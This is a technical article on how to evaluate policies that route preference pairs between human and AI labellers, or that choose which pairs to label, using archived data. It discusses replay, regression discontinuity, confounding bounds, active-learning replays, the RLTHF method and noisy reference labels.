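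A policy that learns bases each choice on everything it has seen, so in principle one would have to weight whole sequences of choices by multiplying the weights of the individual choices. Even on a log made by fair coin tosses, a sequence of 100 pairs would have a weight of $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. Li and colleagues' replay avoids this by matching one pair at a time, which it can do because the arriving pairs don't depend on the history.

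When the log is uneven, the team can restore the balance by discarding some of the more common matches. In the example, it keeps every human match and a random one in 19 of the AI matches, which leaves about 100 human labels and 400 AI labels. Every pair then has the same 5% chance of being kept, so the result is a proper replay with the right human share of 20%. However, it keeps only about 500 of the original 10,000 pairs, which is a heavy loss. Dudík and colleagues reduce this loss by also using the discarded pairs to estimate the policy's accuracy with the doubly robust formula, although the policy still learns only from the kept pairs. Their method can also keep more pairs, but this adds a small bias.

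### Logs made by a fixed rule

Many routers contain no randomness. If the old rule sent every pair with AI confidence below 0.7 to a person, a pair with confidence 0.9 had no chance of a human label, and reweighting can't make up for the missing labels. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a team can still learn from such a log, which depends on whether the AI can still label the pairs that went to people.

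If it can, those pairs all have both labels, and the team can calculate the gain from routing as it would if every pair in the archive had both. The calculation needs no weights and no assumptions about why the rule chose those pairs.

The team can also score any policy that sends only some of the same pairs to people, such as one that lowers the threshold to 0.6, because the team has every label that such a policy could request. A higher threshold would send people pairs that have no human label yet. If it sent 500 new pairs from a pool of 10,000, and the AI is right on 350 of them, the human labels could correct up to 150 errors or introduce up to 350. Accuracy on the whole pool could therefore rise by as much as 1.5 points or fall by as much as 3.5, and the team can't narrow that range from the log without further assumptions.

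Palomba and colleagues tried this with seven deferral methods on one artificial and four real datasets. On a set of posts that might contain hate speech, when the best method sent about a tenth of the posts to people, human labels on those posts were 29.5 points more accurate than the AI's. This raised accuracy over the whole set by about 3 points. On a set of galaxy images, people did no better than the AI, and significantly worse when they got a larger share of the images. Having both labels also lets a team look at subgroups. On chest X-rays, sending cases to people improved accuracy for male patients by up to 26 points, but there was no statistically significant improvement for female patients. A team could split preference pairs by language or subject in the same way.

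The AI that relabels the pairs must be the same version that labelled the rest. The team can use a newer model instead, but it would then be testing a different router. The new model will have low confidence on different pairs, and some of those will have no human label.

### Estimating the effect at the cutoff

Sometimes AI labels can no longer be obtained, perhaps because the provider has withdrawn the model. Each pair then has only a human label or only an AI label, depending on its side of the cutoff. For this case, Palomba and colleagues use *regression discontinuity*, a method that dates from a 1960 study of scholarships. Students who just reached the mark for an award are nearly the same as those who just missed it, so a sudden difference in their later outcomes is probably due to the award.

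Pairs with confidence 0.699 and 0.701 are also nearly alike, but people labelled the first and the AI the second. If accuracy is 74% just below the cutoff and 68% just above it, asking a person is worth about 6 points for pairs at the cutoff. Writing $s$ for the AI's confidence and $c$ for the cutoff below which people label,

$$\lim_{s\uparrow c}E[r\mid s]-\lim_{s\downarrow c}E[r\mid s]=E[H-A\mid s=c]$$

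In practice, one fits a line to the results on each side of the cutoff, giving more weight to pairs near it, and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff.

The equation depends on the *continuity assumption* that people's accuracy would have changed smoothly across the cutoff if they had labelled the pairs on both sides, and that the AI's would have too if it had labelled both sides. The assumption fails if something other than the labeller's ability changes at the same point. For instance, people might take extra care over pairs that they know the AI found difficult.

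Nobody can verify the assumption directly, because it concerns labels that don't exist, but some checks can cast doubt on it. If an unusual number of pairs sit just on one side of the cutoff, somebody may have adjusted the scores. A jump at the cutoff in something routing can't affect, such as prompt length, suggests that the pairs on the two sides differ. Jumps in accuracy at confidence levels where the labeller didn't change suggest this too.

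The estimate applies only at the threshold, so it can show which way to move the threshold but not how far. At the threshold that gives the highest accuracy, the jump should be close to zero, because accuracy there doesn't depend on who labels the next pair. Palomba and colleagues found this pattern in their artificial data. The effect of asking a person was −36 points when the rule sent 80% of items to people and +49 points when it sent 40%. It was not significantly different from zero between 50% and 60%, where accuracy peaked. A team that pays for human labels should stop sooner, when the gain no longer justifies the price.

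The real datasets were much less informative. Most estimates were not statistically significant, which the researchers attributed to small test sets (roughly 900 to 5,000 items) and small differences between people and the AI near the cutoff. Another problem is that if an AI reports its confidence only in steps of ten points, there are no pairs just beside the cutoff to compare.

Past changes to the threshold can help. If a team used 0.6 one month and 0.8 the next, with similar annotators and the same AI, it may be able to estimate the effect for all confidence levels in between. This requires the relationship between the AI's accuracy and its confidence to be similar in both months.

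### Hidden reasons for past routing

All the methods so far rely on knowing how the old router chose, or on having both labels. But in many teams a person can also send a pair to annotators because it looks odd or a customer complained about something similar. If the log doesn't record the reason, pairs that look identical in it may have had very different chances of a human label. Statisticians call this problem *confounding*, and *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) lists query difficulty, user group and routing strategy as common sources of it.

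Suppose half of the pairs are tricky in a way the log doesn't record. The person in charge notices which pairs are tricky and sends 80% of them to annotators, but only 20% of the others.

| | Tricky pairs | Plain pairs | All pairs | Pairs with this label in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 60% | 90% | 75% | 66% |
| AI right | 40% | 90% | 65% | 80% |

People's labels are ten points more accurate overall, but in the log they look fourteen points less accurate. Weighting doesn't help because, judging from the log, every pair had a 50% chance of going to a person. The doubly robust estimate also fails because a model trained on the log learns the same distorted accuracies.

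Rerunning the AI on every pair shows that its accuracy is 65% overall and 50% on the pairs that people labelled, compared with 66% for people on those same pairs. That 16-point advantage is real for those pairs, whatever the hidden reason. The rerun doesn't show how accurate people would have been on the pairs that went to the AI.

Courts have a similar difficulty, known as the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision-maker's choices determine which outcomes anyone can observe. When a judge demands cash bail, nobody finds out what the defendant would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, partly solved this problem with an experiment in Wisconsin. They could not randomise the judge's decisions, so they randomised whether the judge saw a risk-scoring algorithm's recommendation. This let them estimate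 how much the recommendation changed the judge's accuracy, without assuming anything about the judge's private reasons. The change was not statistically significant. They could calculate only a range of possible results for the algorithm deciding alone, because the experiment never tried that, but the range was narrow enough to show that the algorithm would do worse than the judge.

*Sensitivity bounds* apply the same idea to a log. The team assumes a limit on how strongly the hidden reasons affected past routing, and calculates the best and worst results within that limit. In the example, half of the pairs went to people, so each human label stands for two pairs on average. Suppose the hidden reasons changed the odds of a human label by a factor of at most four in either direction. Each pair then had between a 20% and an 80% chance of going to a person, so each human label stands for at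 least $1/0.8=1.25$ pairs. In the worst case, all the correct labels have this minimum weight, and people's accuracy over all pairs is $0.66\times1.25/2\approx41\%$. In the best case, all the wrong labels have it, and the accuracy is $1-0.34\times1.25/2\approx79\%$.

| Largest effect of hidden reasons on the odds of a human label | Possible human accuracy over all pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
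| Factor of 2 | 49.5% to 74.5% |
| Factor of 4 | 41% to 79% |
| No limit | 33% to 83% |

The true figure of 75% lies just outside the range for a factor of 2, because the real factor was 4. The team can't tell from the log which limit is right, so it has to argue for one from what it knows about how people made the decisions. The AI's 65% falls inside every range in the table, so the team can't use these bounds to determine which labeller is better.

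An inconclusive range may still be useful to a router. In *A Causal Target for Learning to Defer Under Hidden Confounding*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a system to hand a case to a human expert more often when the bounds for the possible actions overlap, because the expert may know what the data omit. They tested it only on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

Preference labelling also has an advantage over bail, because a team can still send an old pair to a person for the missing label, whereas nobody can rerun a bail hearing. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) takes a related approach to comparing language models, using a small randomised experiment for unbiased labels and a much larger log for everything else. In the example above, having people label a random 400 of the pairs that the AI labelled would cost $268 at Lee and colleagues' price of $0.67 per label. People would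 be right on about 84% of them, give or take 4 points. Combined with the 66% already in the log, that puts human accuracy over all pairs at about 75%, with a margin of around 2 points instead of a range of 38.

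## How is a policy that chooses which pairs to label tested on an old dataset?

On a fully labelled dataset, a replay can answer every request that a selector makes, but scoring the result is harder than it is for a router. A team can judge a router by how accurate its labels are, but a selector may buy perfectly accurate labels that teach a reward model nothing new. The team therefore has to train a model on the chosen pairs and see how good it is:

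1. Set aside some labelled pairs for testing. Hide the labels of the rest, which form the pool.
2. Reveal the labels of a small random set of pairs, called the *seed*, and train a reward model on them.
3. Use the selector to score every pair left in the pool.
4. Reveal the labels of the highest-scoring batch and add those pairs to the training set.
5. Retrain the reward model on everything revealed so far, and measure it on the test pairs.
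6. Go back to step 3 until the label budget runs out.

The team then runs the same loop with the same seed, batch size and budget, but chooses pairs at random in step 3. It repeats both runs with several other seeds.

The result is two curves of test performance against the number of labels. Suppose random choice reaches 70.0% accuracy with 20,000 labels and 70.5% with 30,000, while a selector reaches 70.5% with 20,000. The selector saves a third of the labels, worth $6,700 at Lee and colleagues' price, but gains only half a percentage point with the same number of labels. Learning curves flatten as labels accumulate, so a small gain in accuracy can look like a large saving, and it helps to report both the gain and the saving.

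The loop can't test selectors that choose among answers the trained model has just written, such as those in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) and *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026).

### Why the model has to learn from the whole chosen set

A router's accuracy is a sum with one term per pair, so a team can work out each pair's contribution once and reuse it for any router. This doesn't work for a selector. If $V(S)$ is the test performance of a model trained on the set of pairs $S$, the value of one more label is

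$$V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)$$

which depends on what is already in $S$. Suppose pairs A and B are two comparisons of very similar answers to the same prompt, and C is about something else. On its own, A would raise accuracy by 3 points, B by 3 and C by 2. But A and B together might raise it by only 3.2, because B mostly repeats A, while A and C raise it by 5. A selector that scores pairs one at a time and takes the top two will buy A and B. Experimenters call this kind of dependence *interference*.

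Replay avoids collecting new labels but doesn't save computing, since every selector still needs its own series of training runs. Two selectors whose choices differ only slightly in the first round can end up with very different sets of labelled pairs.

### A replay on human judgements of summaries

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, ran this loop on human preference labels that other researchers had published in 2020. The pool contained 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used another 50,719 pairs as the test set and 33,083 more to decide when to stop training in each round. They also tested every model on 2,284 pairs of summaries of news articles, a kind of text not in the pool.

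The reward model was a group of small networks on top of a language model with 7 billion parameters. The researchers kept the language model frozen, so they could compute its output for each pair once and train only the small networks. They retrained these from scratch after every batch, so that the choice of each batch would depend less on the previous one.

One of the selectors they tested was BALD, a standard rule that looks for pairs on which the networks disagree. If network $k$ gives the first answer a probability $p_k$ of winning, the score is

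$$U=h\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k h(p_k)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit at 50% and close to 0 when the outcome is nearly certain. If every network says 50%, both terms are 1 and the score is 0. The networks agree that the pair is a near-tie, and a label would be little more than a coin toss. If half of the networks say 95% and half say 5%, the average is still 50%, but each network is confident, so the score is about 0.71. Here a label would indicate which networks are right.

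BALD did no better than random choice on the Reddit test set, even though it is a sensible way to avoid collecting noisy labels. Melo and colleagues traced the problem to redundant choices. The pool had only about 14,000 different prompts, with six to seven pairs for each, and only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct. Presumably, networks that disagree about one pair of summaries of a post often disagree about the others too, so those pairs all get high scores.

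Their own selector, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts that are unlike those already chosen:

$$U(x,y_1,y_2)+\beta\,\hat{\mathcal H}(X\cup\{x\})$$

The second term estimates how widely the chosen prompts $X$ would be spread if the selector added $x$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. BAL-PM updates this term after each pick within a batch because doing so only requires counting neighbours, whereas updating $U$ would require retraining the networks. In nearly all of its batches, every prompt was different. Averaged over five runs, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same performance on the Reddit test set, and 68% fewer on the news articles. The saving on Reddit was about the same (31% to 33%) when Melo and colleagues used base models with 70 and 140 billion parameters.

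BALD did beat random choice on the news articles, with the same chosen pairs and trained networks as in the Reddit test, so its advantage over random choice depends on the test set. A team that expects to use its reward model on new kinds of prompts should include such prompts in the test, or it may reject a selector that would have helped.

The labelling budget leaves out the 33,083 labelled pairs used to decide when to stop training. All the selectors had these pairs, so the ranking is fair, but a team starting without labels would have to pay about $22,000 for that many at Lee and colleagues' price. It could use far fewer, though its models would then probably stop training at less suitable points. The researchers measured success by the probability that the reward model gave to the human choices, and left the effect on a trained language model for future work.

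### Newer selectors and what an archive can supply

Arena is a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for one, a tie or "both bad". *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) uses stored Arena data to test a method that chooses which votes to reveal. The method uses those votes to estimate how much results would change on average if Arena showed every model equally often, rather than to train a reward model. With all the votes, the change is a drop of about 0.01, from 0.967 to 0.958.

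With 30% of the votes, random choice gave a typical error of 0.0086, almost as large as the effect itself, while the adaptive method's error was 0.0033. For budgets of 30% to 50%, the adaptive method needed 37% to 48% fewer labels than random choice for an equally narrow confidence interval. It used scores from existing reward models, including one from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, to predict the votes it had not revealed. Estimating an average is easier than training a reward model, though, because it doesn't require labels that can train a model to judge new answers.

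*Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation* (Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2025) used the Reddit summaries to test a selector in a setting where a team already has some data. The test started with 20% of the data and ran 500 rounds of selection. The final model's shortfall from the best available answer was 57.5% smaller than when data was added at random. Calculating that shortfall requires a score for every answer, which pairwise labels don't provide, so the figure also depends on the model that supplies the scores.

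Some selectors need more than one label for the same pair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* estimates a confidence interval for the difference between the two answers' scores and calculates how far it would have to shrink to exclude zero. A pair with an interval from 0.5 to 4.5 needs no more labels, although the interval is wide, because the first answer is almost certainly better. A pair with an interval from −0.2 to 0.8 is still undecided, so the selector picks it to be labelled again.

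The paper proves that this can save many labels. In its example, all but one of $d$ unrelated pairs have a clear winner, and the last has a score difference of only $\epsilon$. The number of labels needed grows like $d/\epsilon^2$ for a selector that considers only the width of the intervals, and like $d+1/\epsilon^2$ for the new rule. With 20 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is 2,000 labels compared with 120, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

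But most of those 120 labels are new judgements of the same nearly tied pair, and a dataset with one label per pair can't supply them. Revealing the stored label a hundred times would count one judgement as a hundred. A team can forbid repeat requests, as the pool loop above does, but it then tests a different selector from the one in the proof. The paper also reports gains over earlier methods on real preference datasets.

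### Does a replay make selectors look worse or better than they are?

Margatina and Aletras give reasons for both answers. Their first reason for expecting a replay to be too pessimistic is that published datasets are often unusually clean. The people who build a dataset may collect several labels for each item and discard the items on which labellers disagree. The remaining items are more alike than the raw material, so a model trains about as well on one subset as on another, and choosing items carefully helps little.

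Other datasets contain wrong labels, nonsense and repeated items, and a selector based on uncertainty keeps choosing these because the model can't learn to predict them. Margatina and Aletras cite a 2021 study by Karamcheti and colleagues in which all eight selectors failed to beat random choice on a task that involved answering questions about images, because they kept picking clusters of such outliers. In a 2023 study by Snijders and colleagues on a language task, selectors based on uncertainty overtook random choice once the researchers had removed the outliers. A team doing live annotation might have somebody to spot and discard bad items, but a replay usually has no such check.

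Two common practices make a replay too optimistic. Researchers often start from a seed with equal numbers of each label, which they can arrange only because they already know the labels. Their datasets also tend to come from a fixed period, so a random split puts items from the same period in the pool and the test set, whereas a live system has to handle prompts that change over time.

Margatina and Aletras think replays underestimate how well selectors work more often than they overestimate it, and describe replay results as a lower bound. They call this a hypothesis and ask researchers with enough money to test it.

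A live pool may be more varied than a cleaned dataset, which gives the selector more to gain, but it probably also contains more junk, which gives the selector more ways to go wrong. If somebody has to read a pair before rejecting it, the rejected pairs also use up part of the budget. Suppose a team has the budget for people to read 2,500 pairs, and junk makes up 20% of the selector's requests but 4% of a random sample. The selector yields 2,000 usable labels, and random choice yields 2,400. The Snijders result doesn't account for this loss, because the outliers were removed before the test began.

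Poor results in replays may also come from badly tuned models. A replay trains many models, so researchers rarely tune them, while a live team has only one to tune. Ghose and Nguyen (2024), in *On the Fragility of Active Learners for Text Classification*, addressed this by choosing each model's settings on held-out data. They ran 1,050 trials with four selectors and random choice, on five datasets and seven combinations of text representation and classifier. The selectors did worse than random choice in 51.8% of the comparisons. With RoBERTa, a pretrained language model and the strongest option they tried, that fell to 7.7%, but the average gain over random choice was only 1%. Bad tuning therefore can't explain most of the disappointing results. Overly clean pools might explain them, since these trials were also replays on published datasets.

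Replaying several selectors and reporting the winner tends to overstate what a live team would gain, because the team has to pick its selector before it has the labels. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, replayed three selectors on text classification. At least one selector beat random choice in 75% of the combinations of dataset, model and budget, but a given selector did so in only 60.9% of cases. They also found that results could change noticeably with the choice of word vectors.

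An old preference dataset can exaggerate a selection policy's advantage over random choice if many of its pairs share prompts. Random choice from Melo and colleagues' Reddit pool wastes labels on repeated prompts, which BAL-PM was designed to avoid. In a live pool with one pair per prompt, random choice wouldn't have this handicap, and part of BAL-PM's 33% saving might disappear. Some of the saving would probably remain, since removing either half of BAL-PM's score made a difference in their tests.

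At large budgets, a small pool shrinks the measured difference between a selector and random choice. Once each has revealed the labels for 90% of the pool, their training sets are nearly the same, and at 100% they are identical. A team collecting labels live could keep adding new pairs for the selector to choose from.

Calling the replay result a lower bound is therefore too strong, because the error can go in either direction and depends on the archive. A team can check for some of these errors in its own data by rerunning the replay with one pair per prompt, or by removing obvious junk pairs while still counting those the selector requested against its label budget. It can also let the selector choose from older pairs and test the reward model on newer ones. If the selector's lead disappears in one of these runs, the lead depended on what that run changed.

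### Chosen pairs may not suit the next model

A selector chooses pairs that are informative for one particular model. Labels usually stay in use longer than models, so the team will probably train a different reward model on those pairs later.

Lowell and colleagues tested this with three text classifiers: a support vector machine (SVM), which is a simple linear model, and two kinds of neural network, a CNN and an LSTM. Each started with a random 2.5% of the pool and chose more texts until it had 20%. The researchers then trained all three classifiers on each chosen set and repeated the experiment ten times. The LSTM's accuracy shows how much the source of the training set mattered, here with a selector that picks the most uncertain texts:

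| Source of the LSTM's training texts | Film reviews | Subjective or objective | Question types | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 67.2% | 86.7% | 71.5% | 68.0% |
| Chosen for the LSTM | 67.0% | 87.6% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Chosen for the SVM | 65.1% | 86.3% | 72.7% | 66.6% |
| Chosen for the CNN | 65.8% | 85.8% | 71.0% | 66.5% |

The LSTM did better with texts chosen for it than with random texts on two of the four datasets, but texts chosen for another model beat random ones in only one case out of eight. Across all the reported selectors, classifiers and budgets, chosen texts beat random ones 60.9% of the time when used to train the model they were chosen for, but only 37.5% of the time when used to train a different one. A team that expected to change models would usually have done better to label texts at random.

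The results were better for tagging names in text, where chosen sentences consistently helped both the model that chose them and a different one. On one dataset, a simple statistical tagger scored 77.6 when trained on random sentences, 79.1 on sentences it chose itself and 78.7 on sentences chosen by a neural network. So the loss in performance from changing models depends on the task, and neither of these tasks involves preferences.

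Later work has mostly tested whether a selection rule still helps with other models, rather than whether data chosen with one model is good for training another. Ghose and Nguyen tested whether a selector's gains carry over to new datasets and classifiers, with each classifier choosing its own texts. Melo and colleagues found similar savings with three sizes of base model, which is also evidence that the selection rule carries over, but doesn't show that pairs chosen with the 7-billion-parameter model would be good training data for the 140-billion one. Modern reward models may be less affected by training on another model's choices than Lowell and colleagues' classifiers were, because many start from similar pretrained language models, but that is a guess.

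A team can check this without buying any labels by training a different reward model on the chosen pairs after the replay, and another copy of that model on the same number of random pairs. In the earlier example, the selector saved 10,000 labels, or $6,700. If the next reward model needs 10,000 extra labels to make up for a badly matched training set, the team saves nothing overall.

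## Whose judgement counts as correct in a replay?

Most preference archives hold one human label per pair, so a team that replays a router on such an archive can end up using that label both as the human answer the router receives and as the reference for scoring it. The label for every pair the router sends to a person is then automatically scored as correct.

In the formula for the gain from routing, this sets $H_i=1$ for every pair, so the gain becomes

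$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i\,(1-A_i)$$

which can never be negative. Suppose the AI agrees with the stored label on 70% of pairs. A router that sends a random 7% of pairs to people scores $0.93\times70\%+0.07\times100\%=72.1\%$ with no skill at all.

Using the human majority as the reference can make a policy that lowers accuracy appear to raise it. On the 122 low-confidence items in the May 2026 study by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, human labels would have corrected 19 of the AI's mistakes and replaced 22 of its correct labels with wrong ones. Judged against the human majority, at least 41 items would have counted as corrections.

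A team can still compare two routers that use the same number of human labels. The router with the higher score has found more pairs on which the AI and the person disagree. But it gets the same credit whether the AI or the person was wrong, and subtracting the score of a random router doesn't change that.

### How RLTHF chooses pairs for people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) claim in *RLTHF* that a router on preference pairs matches full human labelling with only 6–7% of the human labels. They tested it by replay on two public datasets, HH-RLHF (161,000 comparisons of chatbot answers) and TL;DR (93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries).

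RLTHF starts with a random quarter of the dataset. An AI (GPT-4o in the main tests) labels every pair, and a reward model trains on those labels. RLTHF then uses the reward model to check the labels it learned from, by calculating for each pair

$$\Delta = r(\text{answer the AI preferred}) - r(\text{answer the AI rejected})$$

A large positive $\Delta$ means the label fits the patterns the reward model found across the dataset. A negative $\Delta$ means those patterns favour the other answer, so the label may be a mistake. The values, sorted from highest to lowest, form a curve with two sharp changes of slope, which the researchers call the *elbow* and the *knee*. The *reflection point* is where $\Delta$ is the negative of its value at the elbow, so if the elbow is at 2, the reflection point is at −2.

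| Position in the ranking | Likely state of the AI's labels | What RLTHF does |
|---|---|---|
| Above the elbow | Mostly right | Keeps them |
| Between the elbow and the knee | Mixed | Keeps some, stopping short of the knee |
| Between the knee and the reflection point | Often wrong | Sends a batch to people, starting at the reflection point |
| Below the reflection point | Mostly wrong | Flips them without asking anybody |

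A new reward model then trains on the human-labelled pairs, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that RLTHF kept. The cycle repeats, with people labelling a new batch equal to 1% of the whole dataset. The last reward model labels every pair, and a language model trains on those labels with DPO.

On HH-RLHF, accuracy on separate test pairs was 74.7% with GPT-4o's labels, 89.6% with 6% human labels, and 91.8% for a reward model trained on the relabelled dataset. On TL;DR, the corresponding figures were 78.8%, 88.0% (with 7% human labels), and 89.6%.

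RLTHF's advantage over the baseline with randomly placed human labels comes partly from its choice of pairs and partly from how it trains on the labels. The baseline just mixed the human labels with the AI's. In a test that started from a weaker AI's labels, the researchers switched off RLTHF's repeated copies and the cut-off before the knee. After five rounds, accuracy on HH-RLHF had risen from 75.0% to only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full method.

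### Where RLTHF's human labels came from

Xu and colleagues edited the human labels before using them, as they explain in an appendix. They trained a reward model on all the original labels, found the pairs on which it favoured the answer that people had rejected, and flipped those labels. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. The edited labels were the ground truth in every experiment, so RLTHF also received them when it requested a human judgement.

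The researchers did this because public preference data contain many mistakes, which get mixed up with the hard pairs that RLTHF sends to people and would spread into later rounds. They argue that annotators with far fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes. That is plausible, but they assumed it in the replay instead of testing it, and some of the pairs would still be hard for a careful annotator.

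The edited labels also contain information that a live team wouldn't have. The reward model behind the edits was trained on all 161,000 human labels in HH-RLHF, so the researchers had in effect checked each of the roughly 9,700 labels used in RLTHF against all the others. A team that pays for only 9,700 labels can't do this, which makes the claimed saving hard to accept as it stands.

RLTHF's test pairs are separate from the pairs it bought labels for, so its test accuracy avoids the simplest form of circularity. But its 91.8% accuracy is agreement with labels the researchers edited, apparently in the test set too. By comparison, Lee and colleagues' reward models reached only 72.1% on human labels for harmless replies and 79.3% for summaries. If the researchers flipped a quarter of the test labels, the edited labels match the original human labels on 75% of pairs. RLTHF disagrees with the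 edited labels on 8.2% of pairs. Its agreement with the original labels could therefore be anywhere from about 67%, if all those disagreements are on unflipped pairs, to about 83%, if they are all on flipped pairs.

The comparison of trained language models avoids the circularity because the stored labels are not used for scoring. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training.

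| Labels used for DPO | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| All human labels, as people gave them | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| All human labels, after flipping | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |

RLTHF did best on both datasets, and flipping seems to have improved the HH-RLHF labels. With 4,000 test prompts, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so RLTHF's lead over the flipped labels is about two standard errors, before allowing for variation between training runs. The judge is an AI, and it may favour the same kinds of responses as the reward models that produced the winning labels. The result is good evidence that a cleaned-up dataset can train a better model than the raw one, but weaker evidence about routing, because RLTHF received cleaned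 human labels and the live version would receive raw ones.

### Scoring against a reference that makes mistakes

Suppose a labeller is right on a share $a$ of pairs and the reference on a share $g$, and their mistakes are independent. With two possible labels, they match when both are right or both are wrong, so the measured agreement is

$$ag+(1-a)(1-g)$$

If the reference is right 75% of the time, a perfect labeller scores only 75%, one who is right 90% of the time scores $0.675+0.025=70\%$, and one who is right 80% of the time scores $0.60+0.05=65\%$.

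The better labeller still scores higher, but the difference has shrunk from ten points to five. In general, the difference is multiplied by $2g-1$, which is 0.5 here. Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs.

The AI that agreed with 70% of stored labels could therefore be right on 90% of pairs, while the people who made those labels were right on 75%. In that case, the random router that appeared to gain 2.1 points would have lowered accuracy from 90% to about 89%. Sending every pair to people would produce a perfect score against the stored labels but lower the real accuracy to 75%.

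If a team knows $g$, it can calculate $a$ from the measured agreement. Two independent human labels on a sample of pairs give a rough estimate of $g$. If each annotator is right on a share $g$ of the pairs, they agree on $g^2+(1-g)^2$ of them. *RMB* (2024), a test set for reward models, reports 70% agreement between annotators on which answer is more helpful and 86% on which is less harmful. If those rates are for two annotators, each is right about 82% of the time on helpfulness and 92% on harmlessness. These estimates are too high if the annotators make the same mistakes.

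### When the labeller and the reference share mistakes

Mistakes shared with the reference can make the less accurate of two labellers score higher. If the reference is right on 75% of pairs and a labeller is right on 80%, independent mistakes would make both wrong on 5% of pairs, and the labeller would score 65%. If both are wrong on 10% instead, they are both right on 65%, and the labeller's score rises to 75%. A labeller who is right on 90% of pairs but makes independent mistakes scores only 70%.

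Writing $c$ for the covariance between being right in one and being right in the other, the general formula is

$$ag+(1-a)(1-g)+2c$$

so any tendency to fail on the same pairs adds to the score. For preference pairs, *JABER* gives the example of a wrong label that favours the longer answer. Two judges who both like long answers will approve it, and a method that treats their approvals as independent grows more confident each time. The paper proves that such a method can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label.

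*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) points out that GPT-4 decided which answer was correct for some of the harder chat prompts in RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models. This favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

A reference that people made with AI help can have a milder version. For the human-checked labels in Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues let annotators consult search engines and leading AI models, though the final judgement had to be the annotator's. They later relabelled the same pairs in several ways and measured agreement with those labels:

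| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| AI guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

The researchers take this as evidence that AI guided by people produces better labels than people alone. This may well be true for code and factual questions, where good tools let an annotator check answers that others would have to guess. But the reference labels came from people using AI, so some of the advantage may come from mistakes that both sets of labels share. A third set of labels, from experts who worked without those AI models, would help separate the two explanations.

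### When the AI has already seen the stored labels

An AI labeller that trained on a public preference dataset can agree with a stored label by remembering it. Suppose the AI is normally right on 90% of pairs, the stored labels are right on 75%, and the AI has memorised the stored labels for a fifth of the pairs. Its agreement with the stored labels rises from 70% to $0.2\times100\%+0.8\times70\%=76\%$, but its accuracy falls from 90% to 87% because it repeats their mistakes on the memorised pairs. On new pairs, its agreement would return to 70%.

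The evidence that this matters for preference data is mostly indirect. *Amulet* (2025), a study of AI judges for long conversations, notes that several reward models on the RewardBench leaderboard were trained on the test data. Its researchers could not find out whether GPT-4o, Claude and the other models they used had been trained on the HH-RLHF training set, because the developers don't publish those details. They found similar trends on their other datasets and concluded that any exposure had not affected the results. Similar trends make a large effect less likely, but they can't rule out an effect of a few points.

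Searching for copied text is a partial solution. Liu and colleagues removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words or word fragments with a benchmark prompt, then repeated the check with runs as short as five. A team can do this only for models whose training data it controls. Paraphrases also get past such filters, as *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) explains, and test items can reach a model through blog posts and teaching materials.

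Dates are easier to check. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used base models from January 2025, so it left out JudgeBench, which is older (October 2024), and kept RewardBench 2 (June 2025). A team could likewise replay a router on pairs that people labelled after the router's AI labeller was released.

A team can look for signs that an AI has memorized labels from an older archive by buying a second human label for a sample of pairs, from similar annotators with the same instructions. Where the old and new labels differ, an AI that has seen neither should match each about half the time. The AI that has memorized a fifth of the stored labels would match the old one about 60% of the time. If annotators are right on 75% of pairs and make independent mistakes, 1,000 new labels would produce about 375 disagreements, enough to detect this ten-point shift. The new labels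 would cost $670 at Lee and colleagues' price.

### Getting a separate reference

The cleanest solution is to store the annotator's label and the correct answer separately. Research on *learning to defer*, which trains a model to hand some cases to a person, usually assumes that both are available, and *Who Should Predict?* (2023) defines its problem with both for every case. But *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey of the field, lists the difficulty of getting both as one of the main limitations. *Designing Closed Human-in-the-loop Deferral Pipelines* (Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi, 2022) considers organisations where the same fallible people supply the training labels and decide the cases the model hands over. Its method needs some prior information about which experts suit which cases.

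A team can measure the gain from routing over using the AI alone by having experts judge only the pairs where the human and AI labels disagree, because routing can't change the label on the rest. In the example with 70% agreement, that is 3,000 of the 10,000 pairs. These expert labels aren't enough to measure the accuracy of the routing policy or of the AI alone.

The experts should not know who gave which label. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of AI customer-service agents, annotators saw the company's rules, the conversation and the agent's actions, but no automated evaluator's verdict. The researchers kept the original labels after settling disagreements, so others can see how much the annotators differed. Even with the same rules, two annotators found it comparatively hard to agree on whether an agent had followed them.

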